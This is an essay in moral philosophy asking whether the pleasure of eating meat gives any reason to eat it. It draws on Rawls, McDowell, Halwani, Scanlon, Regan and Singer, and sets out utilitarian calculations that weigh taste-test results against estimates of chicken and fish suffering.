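Hedonistic utilitarians can answer Lomasky's objection about sadists who enjoy watching torture by saying that their pleasure never outweighs the victim's pain. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 1958) quotes Jeremy Bentham's version of this reply. Bentham thought that even the vilest criminal's pleasure would be unobjectionable if it stood alone, and that we condemn it only because a much greater pain, or the risk of one, always follows. This reply doesn't remove Lomasky's objection, because Bentham still counts the sadists' enjoyment in favour of the torture.

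Many philosophers would not count pleasure gained by wrongdoing in its favour at all. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, describes a dispute about how reasons work, but both sides can agree that sadistic enjoyment is no good reason to do anything. Others think the pleasure makes matters worse. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout, discusses Jonathan Dancy's example of Little Joe, who squishes worms for fun in the rain. Dancy thinks Joe's pleasure is a reason against squishing them. G. E. Moore similarly wrote in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, that pleasure can add to the vileness of a state of things.

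Goldstein (1989) disagrees, arguing in *Pleasure and pain* that all pleasure is good in itself. As the handout notes, a hedonistic utilitarian can explain our reaction to Joe by saying that we are judging him rather than his act. But suppose a dentist secretly enjoys her patients' pain, though she never causes more than she must. Her drilling is justified, and it would be strange to call her enjoyment a small extra reason to drill.

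The sadist enjoys the suffering itself, whereas the diner enjoys a flavour and may regret the suffering. Chappell (2021), in *Conscientious Sadism*, offers a way to test how much this difference matters. He imagines a population who would all get pleasure from one innocent person's torture, and supposes that you can switch off the pleasure centres in their brains while the torture is going on. If they are malicious, he is inclined to think that switching off their pleasure would be good. But he also imagines people in whom the sight of suffering triggers pleasure through a quirk of psychology they don't understand. They don't want anyone to suffer and would prefer to get the pleasure some other way. He thinks switching off their pleasure would be bad, and he doubts that they are really sadists.

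The diner is further still from the sadist, since the animal's suffering doesn't even trigger his pleasure. If his tongue went numb halfway through a lamb chop, the lamb would be no better off, and it would be hard to say that the situation had improved. A gourmet who enjoyed an ortolan more because he knew how it had died would be closer to the sadist. So the sadist's case doesn't show that the diner's pleasure is worthless, though a pleasure can be good once someone has it without being a reason to do what produced it.

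### The stolen violin

Suppose Lena steals her neighbour's violin and plays Bach on it every evening. She takes no pleasure in the theft and would be just as happy with an equally good violin of her own. Her enjoyment passes Chappell's test, because the neighbour would be no better off without it. But her enjoyment isn't even a weak reason for refusing to return the violin, and it still wouldn't be if she enjoyed playing twice as much.

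Rawls explains why with the much graver example of slavery. He thinks the slaveholder's gains have "no weight at all", because the slaveholder has no moral title to them. This holds even if the slaveholder is no sadist and only wants cheap labour. Rawls agrees that slavery is unjust, but he rejects the argument that it is unjust because the slaveholder gains less than the slave and society lose, since that argument still counts the gains. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he says more generally that interests that require injustice have no value, so they can't override the claims of justice.

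This fits Lena, who has no title to her evenings with the violin, and the man who got a woman into bed by lying about his politics. But Rawls is describing what people may claim from one another under principles they could all accept, and animals can't accept or reject principles. To extend his argument to animals, a critic of meat would have to show that a lamb has a title to its own life that is something like the neighbour's title.

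Changing the story makes the rule less clear. An hour before a concert, a soloist's violin cracks. A colleague has left an equally good one in the dressing room, and nobody can reach him. The soloist borrows it, plays to two thousand people and puts it back undamaged. Many of us would think this permissible, or at least far easier to defend than borrowing the violin to amuse herself for five minutes. If that is right, the audience's pleasure counts in favour of using someone's property without permission, and the amount of pleasure matters.

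The pleasure of music can therefore still count when it depends on overriding somebody's claim. It seems to count for nothing only when no amount of enjoyment could outweigh that claim. The same may be true of the pleasure of food. If painlessly killing one puppy would restore a man's enjoyment of all food for life, someone who hesitates to forbid it is already giving the man's enjoyment some weight against the puppy.

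### What a virtuous person notices

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes how considerations can drop out of a good person's thinking. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence, or self-control. A continent soldier masters his desire to run away, while a courageous one stands firm without that struggle. McDowell argues that we can't explain this difference if both soldiers weigh the danger against their duty, because anyone who gives the danger some weight as a reason to run would presumably feel some inclination to run. He concludes that the courageous soldier's duty "silences" the danger rather than outweighing it, so he sees the danger perfectly well but doesn't see it, in that situation, as any reason to leave.

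In *Virtuous Construal*, Vigani (2019) gives a more everyday example. A man drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing, and a virtuous woman behind him picks it up and returns it. She knows what a hundred dollars would buy, but she doesn't weigh a shopping trip against the man's loss and find the trip slightly less important. A continent person would also return the money, but would feel a pang at giving it up.

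A person who thinks this way about meat knows that veal is delicious but ignores this when she decides what to order. Many long-standing vegetarians seem to think this way. But Vigani stresses that McDowell's claim covers only situations in which virtue clearly requires something. A virtuous person may still weigh reasons in other situations, and a defender of meat will say that choosing what to have for dinner is usually such a situation.

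A vegetarian's indifference to veal doesn't show that its flavour is no reason to eat it. Vigani allows that a vicious person may be just as single-minded as a virtuous one, and see a dropped bill only as a chance to get richer. A gourmet absorbed in his veal may likewise feel no pull from the calf's suffering, but we wouldn't conclude that the suffering counts for nothing.

### Temperance

Halwani (2020), in *Temperance and Eating Meat*, develops a similar ideal from temperance, another of Aristotle's virtues. He thinks temperance involves wanting the right things as well as not eating too much. Like Aristotle, he separates the appetite for nourishment from preferences for particular foods, which reveal more about a person. A starving man has little choice about what he eats, but a man who regularly orders steak for its taste, knowing how the animal was harmed, shows that he doesn't much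 value its welfare.

Halwani assumes that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and asks how a temperate person would feel about it. She wouldn't find the idea of a factory-farmed hamburger appealing. If she had to eat one, perhaps out of respect for a host's religion or culture, she wouldn't enjoy the experience. She might still find the taste pleasant, but Halwani doesn't consider this a fault, because meat from a good farm could taste exactly the same. People who have given up meat but still feel tempted by it are continent rather than temperate, which he says is "nothing to scoff at". He concludes that most people are not temperate about meat.

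Halwani's closest parallel to the stolen violin is a bowl of strawberries that immigrants picked under terrible conditions. Wanting strawberries isn't wrong, but he is inclined to think a temperate person wouldn't want these. He is prepared to accept that if most food has a similar history, she will enjoy very little of it. He also offers a milder view, on which one temperate person might want the strawberries because the work at least supported the pickers' families, while another might not.

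Humanely raised meat is a harder case, because whether a temperate person would want it depends on whether killing the animals is wrong. If their deaths harm them enough to make the killing wrong, she won't want it. If there are plausible reasons to think the killing justified, a temperate person may want it, though she might still refuse it out of compassion. Roadkill and meat grown from cells may be the only kinds she would desire, since nobody kills an animal to get them. Halwani raises doubts even about those, and about plant-based burgers, which imitate a product with a cruel history.

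Halwani is most interested in the possibility that we should see animals as fellow creatures who are not food, much as we see one another. This would rule out all meat. The usual arguments against eating meat, by contrast, don't suggest that a cow killed by lightning is not something to eat, as Cora Diamond observed. A person who saw animals as fellow creatures in Halwani's sense wouldn't eat roadkill, however well it was cooked, just as she wouldn't eat her neighbour. Halwani finds this view plausible but doesn't claim to have established it. A meat eater who sees a lamb as both a fellow creature and a possible dinner would need some further reason to stop seeing it as food.

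### Whether the argument is circular

All this suggests a short argument against the defence from pleasure.

1. Pleasure gained by acting wrongly gives no reason for the act.
2. Eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.
3. So the pleasure of eating factory-farmed meat gives no reason to eat it.

A defender of meat can accept the first premise. He denies the second, because he thinks the pleasure is great enough to make eating meat permissible. The critic can't then use the conclusion to prove him wrong, because she had to assume he was wrong to reach it.

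She might weaken the first premise so that a pleasure counts for nothing if getting it is even pro tanto wrong, but this would rule out far too many benefits. Tom's bad back made it permissible for him to stay at home despite his promise. If no benefit of breaking a promise could count, neither could his avoiding a week of pain.

Cullity faces a related difficulty in saying which enjoyments give no reason to act. Sadism is unlikely to be the only exception, since people also enjoy malice that isn't sadistic, the spectacle of harm without malice, and destruction that hurts nobody. He suggests that the only short way to cover all these cases is to say that a person has a reason to do what he would "morally permissibly enjoy". We would then have to know whether eating meat is permissible before we could tell whether the pleasure counts in its favour.

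The case of the sadistic dentist avoids the circularity. Her enjoyment counts for nothing even though her drilling is right, so it must be discounted because she enjoys her patients' pain. But this explanation doesn't apply to a diner who enjoys only the flavour of his lamb, since he takes no pleasure in an animal's pain.

Rawls avoids the circle in another way. He decides that slavery is unjust by asking whether slave and slaveholder could both accept the principle behind it, and only then discards the slaveholder's gains. A critic of meat would likewise have good grounds for ignoring the diner's pleasure if she first established, by an independent argument, that animals have a right not to suffer or die for our food, whatever we gain by it. But Lomasky, among others, thinks animals have no right not to be killed.

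Halwani doesn't try to avoid the circularity, because he never uses temperance to show that eating meat is wrong. He says that virtue responds to right and wrong rather than creating them. When he defends his assumption about factory farming, he points to the cruelty of the farms and says that the pleasure of eating the meat can't compare. He weighs the pleasure against the cruelty first, and expects a temperate person to stop wanting it only after finding that the cruelty outweighs it. This order seems right, and it takes the diner's pleasure into account.

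### What a person loses by giving up meat

Anna will miss her grandmother's goose, so it is hard to believe that she loses nothing by giving up meat. But if the pleasure of meat gives no reason to eat it, giving it up may seem to be no loss. McDowell says something close to this in a passage that Vigani quotes, where he claims that no sacrifice that an excellent life demands "can count as a genuine loss".

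The philosopher Jeffrey Seidman objects with the case of a shopkeeper who closes his family's business because he could save it only by dishonesty. Seidman asks why the shopkeeper struggled so hard to keep the shop open if closing it is no loss to him. Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, agrees that acting virtuously can involve a loss, and adds that a wise person recognises that loss.

Vigani replies that McDowell is describing only the shopkeeper's reasoning about what to do. The prospect of losing the shop gives him no reason to cheat, but its closure still makes his life worse in some ways, and he may well grieve. Similarly, Lena misses the violin badly after returning it, but this doesn't mean she had any reason to keep it.

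Haug (2022), in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, thinks this compromise is unstable. If a virtuous person sees value in what she gives up and is sad to lose it, he finds no principled reason why she shouldn't also feel tempted to keep it. Virtue would then differ from self-control only in degree. He may be right, but this is a problem for McDowell's picture of virtue rather than for the idea of a cancelled reason, since Lena may still long for the violin ten years later without her longing being a reason to steal it again.

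Halwani answers the objection about loss differently. He supposes that meat tastes better than the alternatives, and compares it to an installation in which an artist leashes dogs and leaves them to starve, to make a point about the audience's unwillingness to help. However powerful the work is, he thinks the treatment of the dogs seriously compromises the value of experiencing it, especially since people can get similar experiences elsewhere. An autonomist about art would say that the installation might be no worse as art and still be morally indefensible. The availability of similar experiences is a better point, but it shows only that the loss is smaller, not that it counts for nothing.

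Whether the pleasure is outweighed or cancelled also affects how we should judge people who give up meat. If it is outweighed, they have given up a pleasure that counted in favour of eating it. If it is cancelled, they are more like Lena, whose neighbour hardly owes her thanks for returning the violin. This is harder to reconcile with Kazez's view that vegans are often praiseworthy.

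## Adding up enjoyment and suffering

If a diner's pleasure counts in favour of eating lamb, he still has to show that it counts for enough. Utilitarians propose adding up the pleasure and pain of everyone affected, animals included, and seeing which choice leaves the better total. For a single meal, their test is an inequality. Eating the meat is justified only if

G > w × H

G is what the diner gains by choosing meat over the best meal without it. H is the harm the meal does to animals. If one chicken makes ten meals, H is a tenth of the harm to that chicken. The last term, w, is the weight a person gives to an animal's welfare compared with a human's. If w is a tenth, a hen's pain matters a tenth as much as the same amount of pain in a person.

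Classical utilitarians set w at 1. Whether anything could justify a lower number is a question about equality, but people who favour one can still use the test. Thinking that a hen feels less than a person would is a reason to lower H rather than w, and lowering both for that reason would count the same doubt twice.

Since people disagree about w, it helps to find the value at which the two sides balance. If G = w × H, then dividing both sides by H gives

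w = G / H

The break-even weight is G, the diner's enjoyment, divided by H, the animals' suffering. If G is 2 and H is 40, the break-even weight is one twentieth, so the enjoyment outweighs the suffering only for someone who gives animals less weight than that. A thorough utilitarian would also count the farmer's income, the diner's health and the effect on the climate, but a defence of meat based on pleasure has to rely on G.

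### How much better meat tastes

Van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto (2026), in *Open-Source Benchmarking of Plant-Based and Animal Meats*, analyse one of the largest blind taste tests so far. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 2,684 American meat eaters went to restaurants in San Francisco and New York, where each tasted five plant-based versions and one animal version of a single food, such as bacon or meatballs. They tasted the versions in random order, without knowing which was which, and rated each from 1 ("dislike very much") to 7 ("like very much").

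Meat scored 5.7 on average across the 14 foods. The best plant-based product for each food averaged 5.0, and plant-based products as a whole averaged 4.3. Meat outscored the best plant-based product by 2.08 points for bacon, 1.49 for steak and 1.14 for unbreaded chicken strips, but by only 0.31 for burgers. The gaps for chicken nuggets (0.14) and unbreaded chicken fillets (0.08) were too small to distinguish from chance. People's preferences differed widely even when the averages were close. In the fillet test, 40% preferred the chicken and 32% preferred the plant-based version.

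The test could understate the gap for several reasons. Van den Bedem and colleagues note that choosing the highest-rated plant-based product shows the plant-based side at its best. The meat was the best-selling product, and a good butcher could probably supply something better. Cotto also works for NECTAR, the organisation behind the tests, which wants meat substitutes to improve. *The meatball matchup* (St. Pierre, Koosis and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study at a university dining hall, found a clear preference for meat. Its 116 diners rated meatballs made with beef as tastier and moister than two plant-based kinds.

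But these tests compare meat only with imitations of it, and the best meatless meal may be something else, such as a mushroom risotto. The gap might also shrink as people get used to a new diet. After months on a low-salt diet, for example, people come to prefer less salt in their soup. NECTAR excluded vegetarians and vegans, so its tests can't show whether anything similar happens with meat.

### How much pain goes into a meal

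For chickens, the most detailed estimates of H come from the Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment*, which compares fast-growing and slower-growing breeds. The institute's researchers estimate how long an average bird spends in pain. They count any bad feeling as pain, including hunger and frustration, and sort it into four levels: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. A bird can mostly ignore annoying pain. Hurtful pain disrupts its life but doesn't stop it from eating or foraging. Disabling pain prevents almost all normal activity and enjoyment. Excruciating pain is intolerable even for a few seconds, according to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*.

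Suppose that lameness lasts for the final ten days of a bird's life, that the bird is awake for 17 hours a day, and that the pain is disabling for a fifth of its waking hours. A lame bird then spends 34 hours in disabling pain. If half of all birds go lame, the average across all birds is 17 hours. The researchers repeat this calculation for each source of pain and add up the results.

They conclude that replacing a breed that reaches 2.5 kilograms in 42 days with one that takes about 56 would spare each bird about 33 hours of disabling pain (a 66% reduction) and 79 hours of hurtful pain (a 24% reduction). These percentages imply that the average fast-growing bird endures about 50 hours of disabling pain and 330 hours of hurtful pain. If none of those hours overlapped, they would fill about half the bird's waking life.

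The institute regards its estimates of the pain the change would prevent as minimums, because they leave out infections, inflamed skin and muscle disorders, all of which are more common in fast-growing birds. But the change could prevent anywhere from 13 to 53 hours of disabling pain, and the range for hurtful pain includes the possibility that slower-growing birds have more of it, since they live two weeks longer. Most of the research comes from northern Europe, often from farms that volunteered and may treat their birds better than others do.

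Researchers can count lame birds, but they have to judge how much lameness hurts. Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* describes a test of how closely such judgements agree. Three poultry scientists who were new to the method, and who didn't know one another's identities, redid four of the Welfare Footprint Institute's estimates using the same published studies. Any two sets of answers usually overlapped by less than half. The scientists agreed more about the severity of brief, acute harms such as electrocution than about lasting ones such as heat stress. The institute's estimates tended to be lower than theirs, so it doesn't seem to exaggerate pain in general. But one of its low estimates was for heat stress in slower-growing birds, and Rethink Priorities notes that this could reflect a bias towards switching to such birds, a reform the institute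 supports.

Other researchers have used the method on fish. Rainbow trout that suffocate in air suffer about 10 minutes of moderate to intense pain on average, or 24 minutes per kilogram, according to the Prindle Institute's *The Feelings of Chickens*. The uncertainty is again large, and Faunalytics' *Rainbow Trouts Experience Extreme Pain Out Of The Water* gives a range of 3.5 to 74 minutes per kilogram. Some physical evidence also suggests that air seriously harms trout. *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare*, a review, reports an experiment in which trout were exercised to exhaustion and some then spent a minute in air. Twelve hours later, 28% of the trout exposed to air were alive, compared with 88% of those that were only exercised.

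The Prindle Institute calculates that a tuna sandwich containing 70 grams of fish causes about 100 seconds of intense suffering. This assumes that tuna die as trout do and that people eat the whole fish. If they eat only half of it, the figure doubles.

### One chicken dinner

To compare G with H, we need a common unit. We can use the point-minute, which is one minute of liking a meal one point more on the seven-point scale. If a man likes chicken one point more than a plant-based substitute and takes half an hour to eat it, G is 30 point-minutes.

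The table shows two calculations for the dinner, one with values that favour the man and one with values that favour the chicken. Both are for an ordinary fast-growing bird.

| Input | Favouring the diner | Favouring the chicken | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra liking for chicken (points) | 1.14 | 0.08 | Measured in blind tests |
| Length of the meal (minutes) | 30 | 20 | Assumed |
| **G (point-minutes)** | **34** | **1.6** | |
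| Disabling pain per bird (hours) | 50 | 50 | Estimated by researchers |
| Hurtful pain per bird (hours) | Ignored | 330 | Estimated by researchers |
| Meals per bird | 10 | 6 | Assumed |
| Badness of disabling pain (points) | 1 | 10 | Assumed |
| Badness of hurtful pain (points) | 0 | 1 | Assumed |
| **H (point-minutes)** | **300** | **8,300** | |
| **Break-even weight (G / H)** | **about 1/9** | **about 1/5,200** | |

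In the column more favourable to the diner, each of the ten meals a chicken provides accounts for five hours (300 minutes) of disabling pain. The dinner is then justified only if a chicken's welfare counts for less than about a ninth as much as a person's. In the other column, the chicken's welfare has to count for less than about one five-thousandth as much.

The choice of chicken product changes the answer by a factor of about 14, because the gap for strips is much larger than the gap for fillets. The assumptions about how bad pain is change it by a factor of about 17, and they are the hardest to defend. In the column that favours the diner, a minute of disabling pain counts as no worse than one point less enjoyment, which is the difference between liking a meal and liking it "somewhat". At that rate, a person should accept five hours of pain too bad to let them work, rest or enjoy anything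 in return for ten slightly nicer dinners, which hardly anyone would do. If disabling pain is ten times as bad as that column assumes, its break-even weight falls to about one ninetieth.

The diner has a stronger case if he buys a slower-growing bird. With 17 hours of disabling pain instead of 50, and all the other assumptions in his favour, his break-even weight rises to a third. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare with other food system priorities*, estimate that every extra dollar per kilogram spent on higher-welfare chicken prevents 15 to 100 hours of intense pain. So even a man who would hate to give up chicken can't easily use his pleasure to justify buying the fast-growing kind, unless he can't afford the slower-growing kind or it tastes much worse to him.

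He may do better still by eating trout. If half the fish is edible, a 150-gram fillet requires about 300 grams of fish and involves about seven minutes of pain. If he enjoys it one point more than the alternative for half an hour, and each minute of pain is as bad as ten points, his break-even weight is about 0.4. But unlike the chicken figure, which covers the bird's life, the trout figure covers only the way the fish dies and leaves out the months a farmed trout spends in a crowded tank.

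The gap in enjoyment is large for steak, and one animal provides hundreds of meals, so H per meal may be fairly low unless cattle suffer far more than chickens do. Chicken nuggets have almost no gap and come from a small animal that suffers a great deal. If so, the appeal to pleasure is probably strongest for steak and weakest for nuggets. A utilitarian who also counted greenhouse gases would judge steak much less favorably.

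These sums leave out the animal's death. If a chicken could have had good years ahead of it, H should be higher. They also leave out any pleasure the chicken had, which someone who accepts the logic of the larder would subtract from H.

### Whether pleasure and pain share a scale

Sums in point-minutes look more precise than they are. The ratings put experiences in order, but they may not measure how far apart they are. The step from "like" to "like very much" could be much bigger than the step from "dislike" to "dislike somewhat", but averaging the ratings counts the two steps as equal.

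The pain levels have the same problem. Disabling pain is worse than hurtful pain, but the definitions don't specify how much worse. *Fighting animal suffering beyond the number of animals* raises the question of whether a minute of excruciating pain is 10 times as bad as a minute of disabling pain, or 1,000 times as bad, and recommends reporting each level separately. This is sensible for comparing two farms, because one may be worse at every level, but it doesn't help a diner weigh animals' pain against his own enjoyment.

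*Feeder Insects* discusses a similar difficulty in zoos, where keepers sometimes feed live insects to predators that would also eat dead ones. The hunt relieves the predator's boredom, and the insect, if it can feel anything, suffers. Most welfare scales only rank such states, so a keeper can't subtract the insect's suffering from the predator's relief. People also disagree about what welfare is. If a good life for a hen includes scratching and dustbathing whether or not she misses them, counting only her minutes of pain leaves out some of the harm.

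One way to find an exchange rate is to imagine one individual going through the hours of pain and then eating the slightly better dinners, and to ask how many dinners would make the whole sequence worth having. The ten-dinner example used this method to show that the diner's column is too generous. But people's answers vary, and a hen's disabling pain may not feel like ours, although the definition of disabling pain relies partly on human experience. Some people might say that no number of slightly nicer dinners would make up for an hour of agony. On their view there is no exchange rate, and the break-even weight for any meal that causes agony is zero.

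Some answers are still more reasonable than others despite this uncertainty. To justify an ordinary chicken dinner, a diner has to either give animals almost no weight, or give them fairly little weight and also assume that disabling pain is only slightly bad. A reasonable person could be much less sure about trout and beef.

### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

Critics of utilitarianism often object that it would require sacrificing one person whenever others gained enough. Nozick describes a position, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", that avoids this objection by adding up gains and losses only when the victim is an animal. It forbids sacrificing a human being for the benefit of others, but allows people to sacrifice an animal only when the benefit to people or other animals is greater than the animal's loss. It doesn't require anyone to make such a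 sacrifice.

Nozick suggests that the position should appeal to a Kantian who thinks there must be something between a person, whom we may not sacrifice, and a stone, to which we may do anything. The position is also stricter about eating meat than its name might suggest, because it counts an animal's happiness as fully as utilitarians count a person's. So w is 1, and the chicken dinner fails in both columns of the table.

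But the position also forbids burdening people for the sake of animals. Nozick wonders whether it would rule out punishing people for cruelty to animals. He also asks whether we could cause slight discomfort to one uninvolved person to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. He suspects that the ban on using people should be a little less strict in such cases.

The position also would not protect animals from Nozick's "utility devourers", who always gain more from an animal than it loses. He adapts them from the utility monster, a standard objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains far more from consuming people than they lose, so utilitarianism seems to require feeding everyone to it. The taste tests suggest that ordinary diners are nothing like utility devourers, since most of them gain a point or two at best. But if a chef invented a sauce that worked only on chicken and gave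 people hours of ecstasy, G might exceed H, and chickens would then lose their protection although nothing about them had changed.

Many diners who each gain a little could have the same effect as one ecstatic diner. Suppose a cook uses a single chicken to flavour a broth for 10,000 people, and each enjoys it one point more for ten minutes. Together they gain 100,000 point-minutes. On the assumptions that favour the chicken, the bird's pain comes to about 50,000 point-minutes, so the broth passes the test even if w is 1.

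Nozick also doubts that happiness is all that matters about an animal's life. If it were, killing an animal painlessly would be fine as long as an equally happy one replaced it, which is roughly what a humane chicken farm does every few weeks. He points out that the same reasoning would allow us to kill and replace a person, which nobody accepts. He also asks whether people might breed animals to be "natural slaves" who are content with whatever we do to them, and whether domestication did something similar. Breeding chickens that couldn't suffer would eliminate their pain, and the slightest preference for chicken would then be enough to justify eating them. He concludes that utilitarianism is incomplete even for animals, but he doesn't say what it leaves out.

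### The transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known argument against adding up small pleasures in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon imagines that heavy equipment has crushed the hand of Jones, a technician in the transmitter room of a television station, and that Jones is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

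A utilitarian has to say that enough viewers would make it right to wait. Scanlon instead compares the objections that individuals could make, without adding them together. Jones could object to an hour of agony, while each viewer could object only to missing fifteen minutes of football. No viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his, however many viewers there are.

The chicken in the broth seems to be in Jones's position. It could object to 50 hours of disabling pain, and no diner could object to anything worse than ten minutes of duller soup. If Scanlon's method applies to the chicken, the number of diners is irrelevant and the cook should leave the chicken out. (Scanlon is mainly concerned with what people owe to one another. He thinks we have reason not to cause animals pain, but he is less sure that we can wrong them in the same sense, and he considers whether trustees could object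 on their behalf.)

But his method can also work against animals, because they can't combine their objections either. Suppose a man eats 25 chickens a year for 50 years. He could object to a principle that forbade this, because he would lose the pleasure of chicken for most of his life. He can add up those pleasures because they are all his. The 1,250 chickens are separate individuals, so each can object only to what it suffers in its own six weeks. On the assumptions that most favour the diner, his lifetime gain comes to more than 400,000 point-minutes, and one chicken's pain comes to 3,000. His objection is then stronger than any single chicken's, so the ban on adding, which we introduced to protect the chicken, seems to let him eat all 1,250.

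A critic of meat could answer that we should consider each chicken separately. To spare a particular chicken, the man has to give up only about ten meals, and it isn't clear why the other 12,490 meals should count. But Scanlon asks whether people could reasonably reject general principles, and the burden a principle places on someone includes what he would lose under it over his whole life. The critic could also deny that many small losses add up to a serious one, even within a single life. A lame chicken has several really bad days, while a man who eats slightly worse dinners for 50 years never has a really bad day because of them.

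### Partial aggregation

Many philosophers find it hard to believe that numbers never matter. If we could save either one person from dying or a thousand people from losing both legs, most of us would save the thousand. But we wouldn't let someone die to cure any number of headaches. According to partial aggregation, weaker claims can add up to outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is serious enough compared with it. Losing both legs is serious enough compared with death, but a headache isn't.

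This protects animals more than Scanlon's comparison of individuals does. The 1,250 chickens can now combine their claims because they are equally strong. Ten minutes of tastier broth is surely too trivial to count against 50 hours of disabling pain, so the 10,000 diners can't combine theirs.

Deciding what makes a claim serious enough is harder. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve suggests asking whether a person could permissibly put that claim first if only he and one other person were involved. I may save my own legs instead of a stranger's life, but I may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. This test works well between people, but to apply it to meat we must already know whether a diner may put his dinner ahead of a chicken's suffering, which is the question we wanted to use the theory to answer.

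The weight given to animals makes this worse. Suppose someone thinks a chicken's pain counts for a thousandth as much as a person's. If he applies this discount before asking whether the diners' claims are serious enough to weigh against the chicken's claim, the chicken's 50 hours count as three minutes, and the taste of the broth may count after all. If he applies it afterwards, the diners' pleasure never enters the sum. Someone who gives animals very little weight will probably prefer to apply the discount first, so partial aggregation mainly constrains people who already take chickens fairly seriously.

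Partial aggregation also faces a general objection. Imagine a long series of pains, starting with one chicken's disabling pain and ending with a mild itch, in which each pain is only slightly milder than the one before but affects a thousand times as many birds. Each step seems to make things worse, because so many more birds suffer from something almost as bad. But if every step does, then enough itches are worse than the disabling pain, which partial aggregation denies. Its defenders have to find a step that doesn't make things worse, or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Both options are awkward, but many people find them easier to accept than the claim that preventing enough itches, or providing enough bowls of soup, could justify torturing someone.

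### Regan's rights view

Tom Regan objects to adding up enjoyment and suffering at all. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he compares the individuals in a utilitarian calculation to cups that hold sweet and bitter liquids. The utilitarian values the liquids, and the cups only as containers. Regan thinks the individuals themselves have value, which he calls inherent value. He attributes it equally to every "subject-of-a-life", meaning an individual with beliefs, desires, memory, feelings and some sense of its own future, whose life can go well or badly for it.

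Regan argues that anyone with inherent value has a right to respectful treatment, so nobody may harm such an individual just to produce a better total. If a pig is a subject-of-a-life, a diner can't justify killing it by showing that G is greater than w times H, even if the diners are ecstatic, there are 10,000 of them, or the death is painless. Regan also considers the taste of meat and the satisfaction of cooking it well, and replies that neither gives anyone a right to eat it.

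The rights view therefore protects the animals it covers more firmly than utilitarianism or partial aggregation does. But Regan also refuses to add up harms when adding them up would favor animals. He imagines four adults and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them. All five will die unless one goes overboard. He thinks it should be the dog, because death deprives a person of more than it deprives a dog. He adds that it would still be right to save the four people if a million dogs had to go overboard.

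Regan's lifeboat case does not support eating meat, even though it lets a person's interests defeat those of any number of animals. Under his principle for such cases, the interests of whoever would be worst off take priority. In the lifeboat that is a person, who stands to lose more than any dog does. At dinner it is plainly the pig, which would lose its life while the diner would lose a flavour. The diner also needs the pig's body, whereas the people in the lifeboat do not use the dog for anything and would be just as safe if it had never been aboard.

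A defender of meat can still deny that animals have rights, as Lomasky does, or that a particular animal is a subject-of-a-life. Regan was most confident that mentally normal mammals aged a year or more are subjects-of-a-life. He chose this group because its members were clear cases, and he recommended giving other animals the benefit of the doubt. But farmers slaughter most pigs and lambs before they are a year old, and the animals people eat in the greatest numbers, chickens and fish, aren't mammals. Regan's case for protecting most of the animals people eat therefore depends on giving them the benefit of the doubt.

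## Equality and the ranking of human excellence

A man whose chicken dinner fails the utilitarian test can make it pass by deciding that a chicken's welfare counts for very little. He might say that people matter more than animals, or that refined pleasures matter more than crude ones and chickens have only the crude kind. Either way, he is ranking some lives or experiences above others, and he may not like the ranking when it places some human beings below others.

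### What equal consideration compares

The philosopher Peter Singer, probably the best-known critic of eating meat, thinks an animal's species gives us no reason to count its pain for less. Under his principle of equal consideration of interests, like interests count alike, whoever has them. In *Equality for Animals?* he argues that we need this principle to explain why human beings are equal, and that once we accept it we can't confine it to humans. People differ in strength, intelligence and kindness, so their equality can't depend on being alike in these ways, but we can still count one person's toothache as much as another's. If intelligence doesn't affect how much a person's toothache counts, Singer sees no reason why it should affect how much a pig's does.

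The principle allows us to treat individuals differently. Singer imagines having only two doses of morphine and finding two earthquake victims, one in agony from a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. He should give both doses to the first, because even her second dose would relieve more pain than the other person's first. The principle also allows for the same act harming some individuals more than others. A slap that makes a baby scream may hardly bother a horse, so we would have to hit the horse much harder to do something equally bad.

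Singer also denies that all lives are equally valuable. A person with plans for the next ten years loses more by dying than an animal with none. *Eating Animals*, a chapter in a philosophy textbook, interprets him as allowing a hungry family to sometimes eat chickens that roamed freely and died painlessly, since chickens probably have few long-term preferences that death would frustrate.

His argument against most of the meat people buy runs roughly as follows.

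1. Like interests count alike, whether people or animals have them.
2. Intensive farming sacrifices important interests of animals, such as their interest in avoiding prolonged pain.
3. It does so to satisfy a minor human interest, which is the marginal gain from eating meat.
4. If like interests count alike, it is wrong to sacrifice important interests to minor ones.
5. So it is wrong to farm animals intensively for the sake of flavour.

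The fourth premise is convincing when one diner's small gain requires one animal's large loss. It is less convincing when thousands of diners share an animal, because Singer, as a utilitarian, must add up their gains.

A gourmet is more likely to object to the third premise. *Eating Animals* asks whether it matters if the lamb comes from a greasy café or a world-famous chef. On Singer's principle it may, because a diner who enjoys the chef's lamb far more has a larger interest in eating it. But the chef's reputation adds nothing beyond that enjoyment, and he can presumably cook vegetables well too. To justify eating the lamb, the gourmet may have to say either that its interests count for less than a person's or that refined enjoyment counts for more than an equal amount of ordinary enjoyment.

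### Graded moral status

Kagan takes the first of these views in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He thinks that animals matter morally, but less than people do, and that some animals matter less than others. He calls the rival view unitarianism because it gives people and animals a single moral status.

Kagan argues that the psychological capacities that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless something special prevents it. He also thinks his view avoids absurd results. Many people believe, for example, that we should give priority to whoever is worst off. Even a contented mouse has a much poorer life than most unhappy people, so if mice had the same status as us, we would apparently owe them a large share of our resources.

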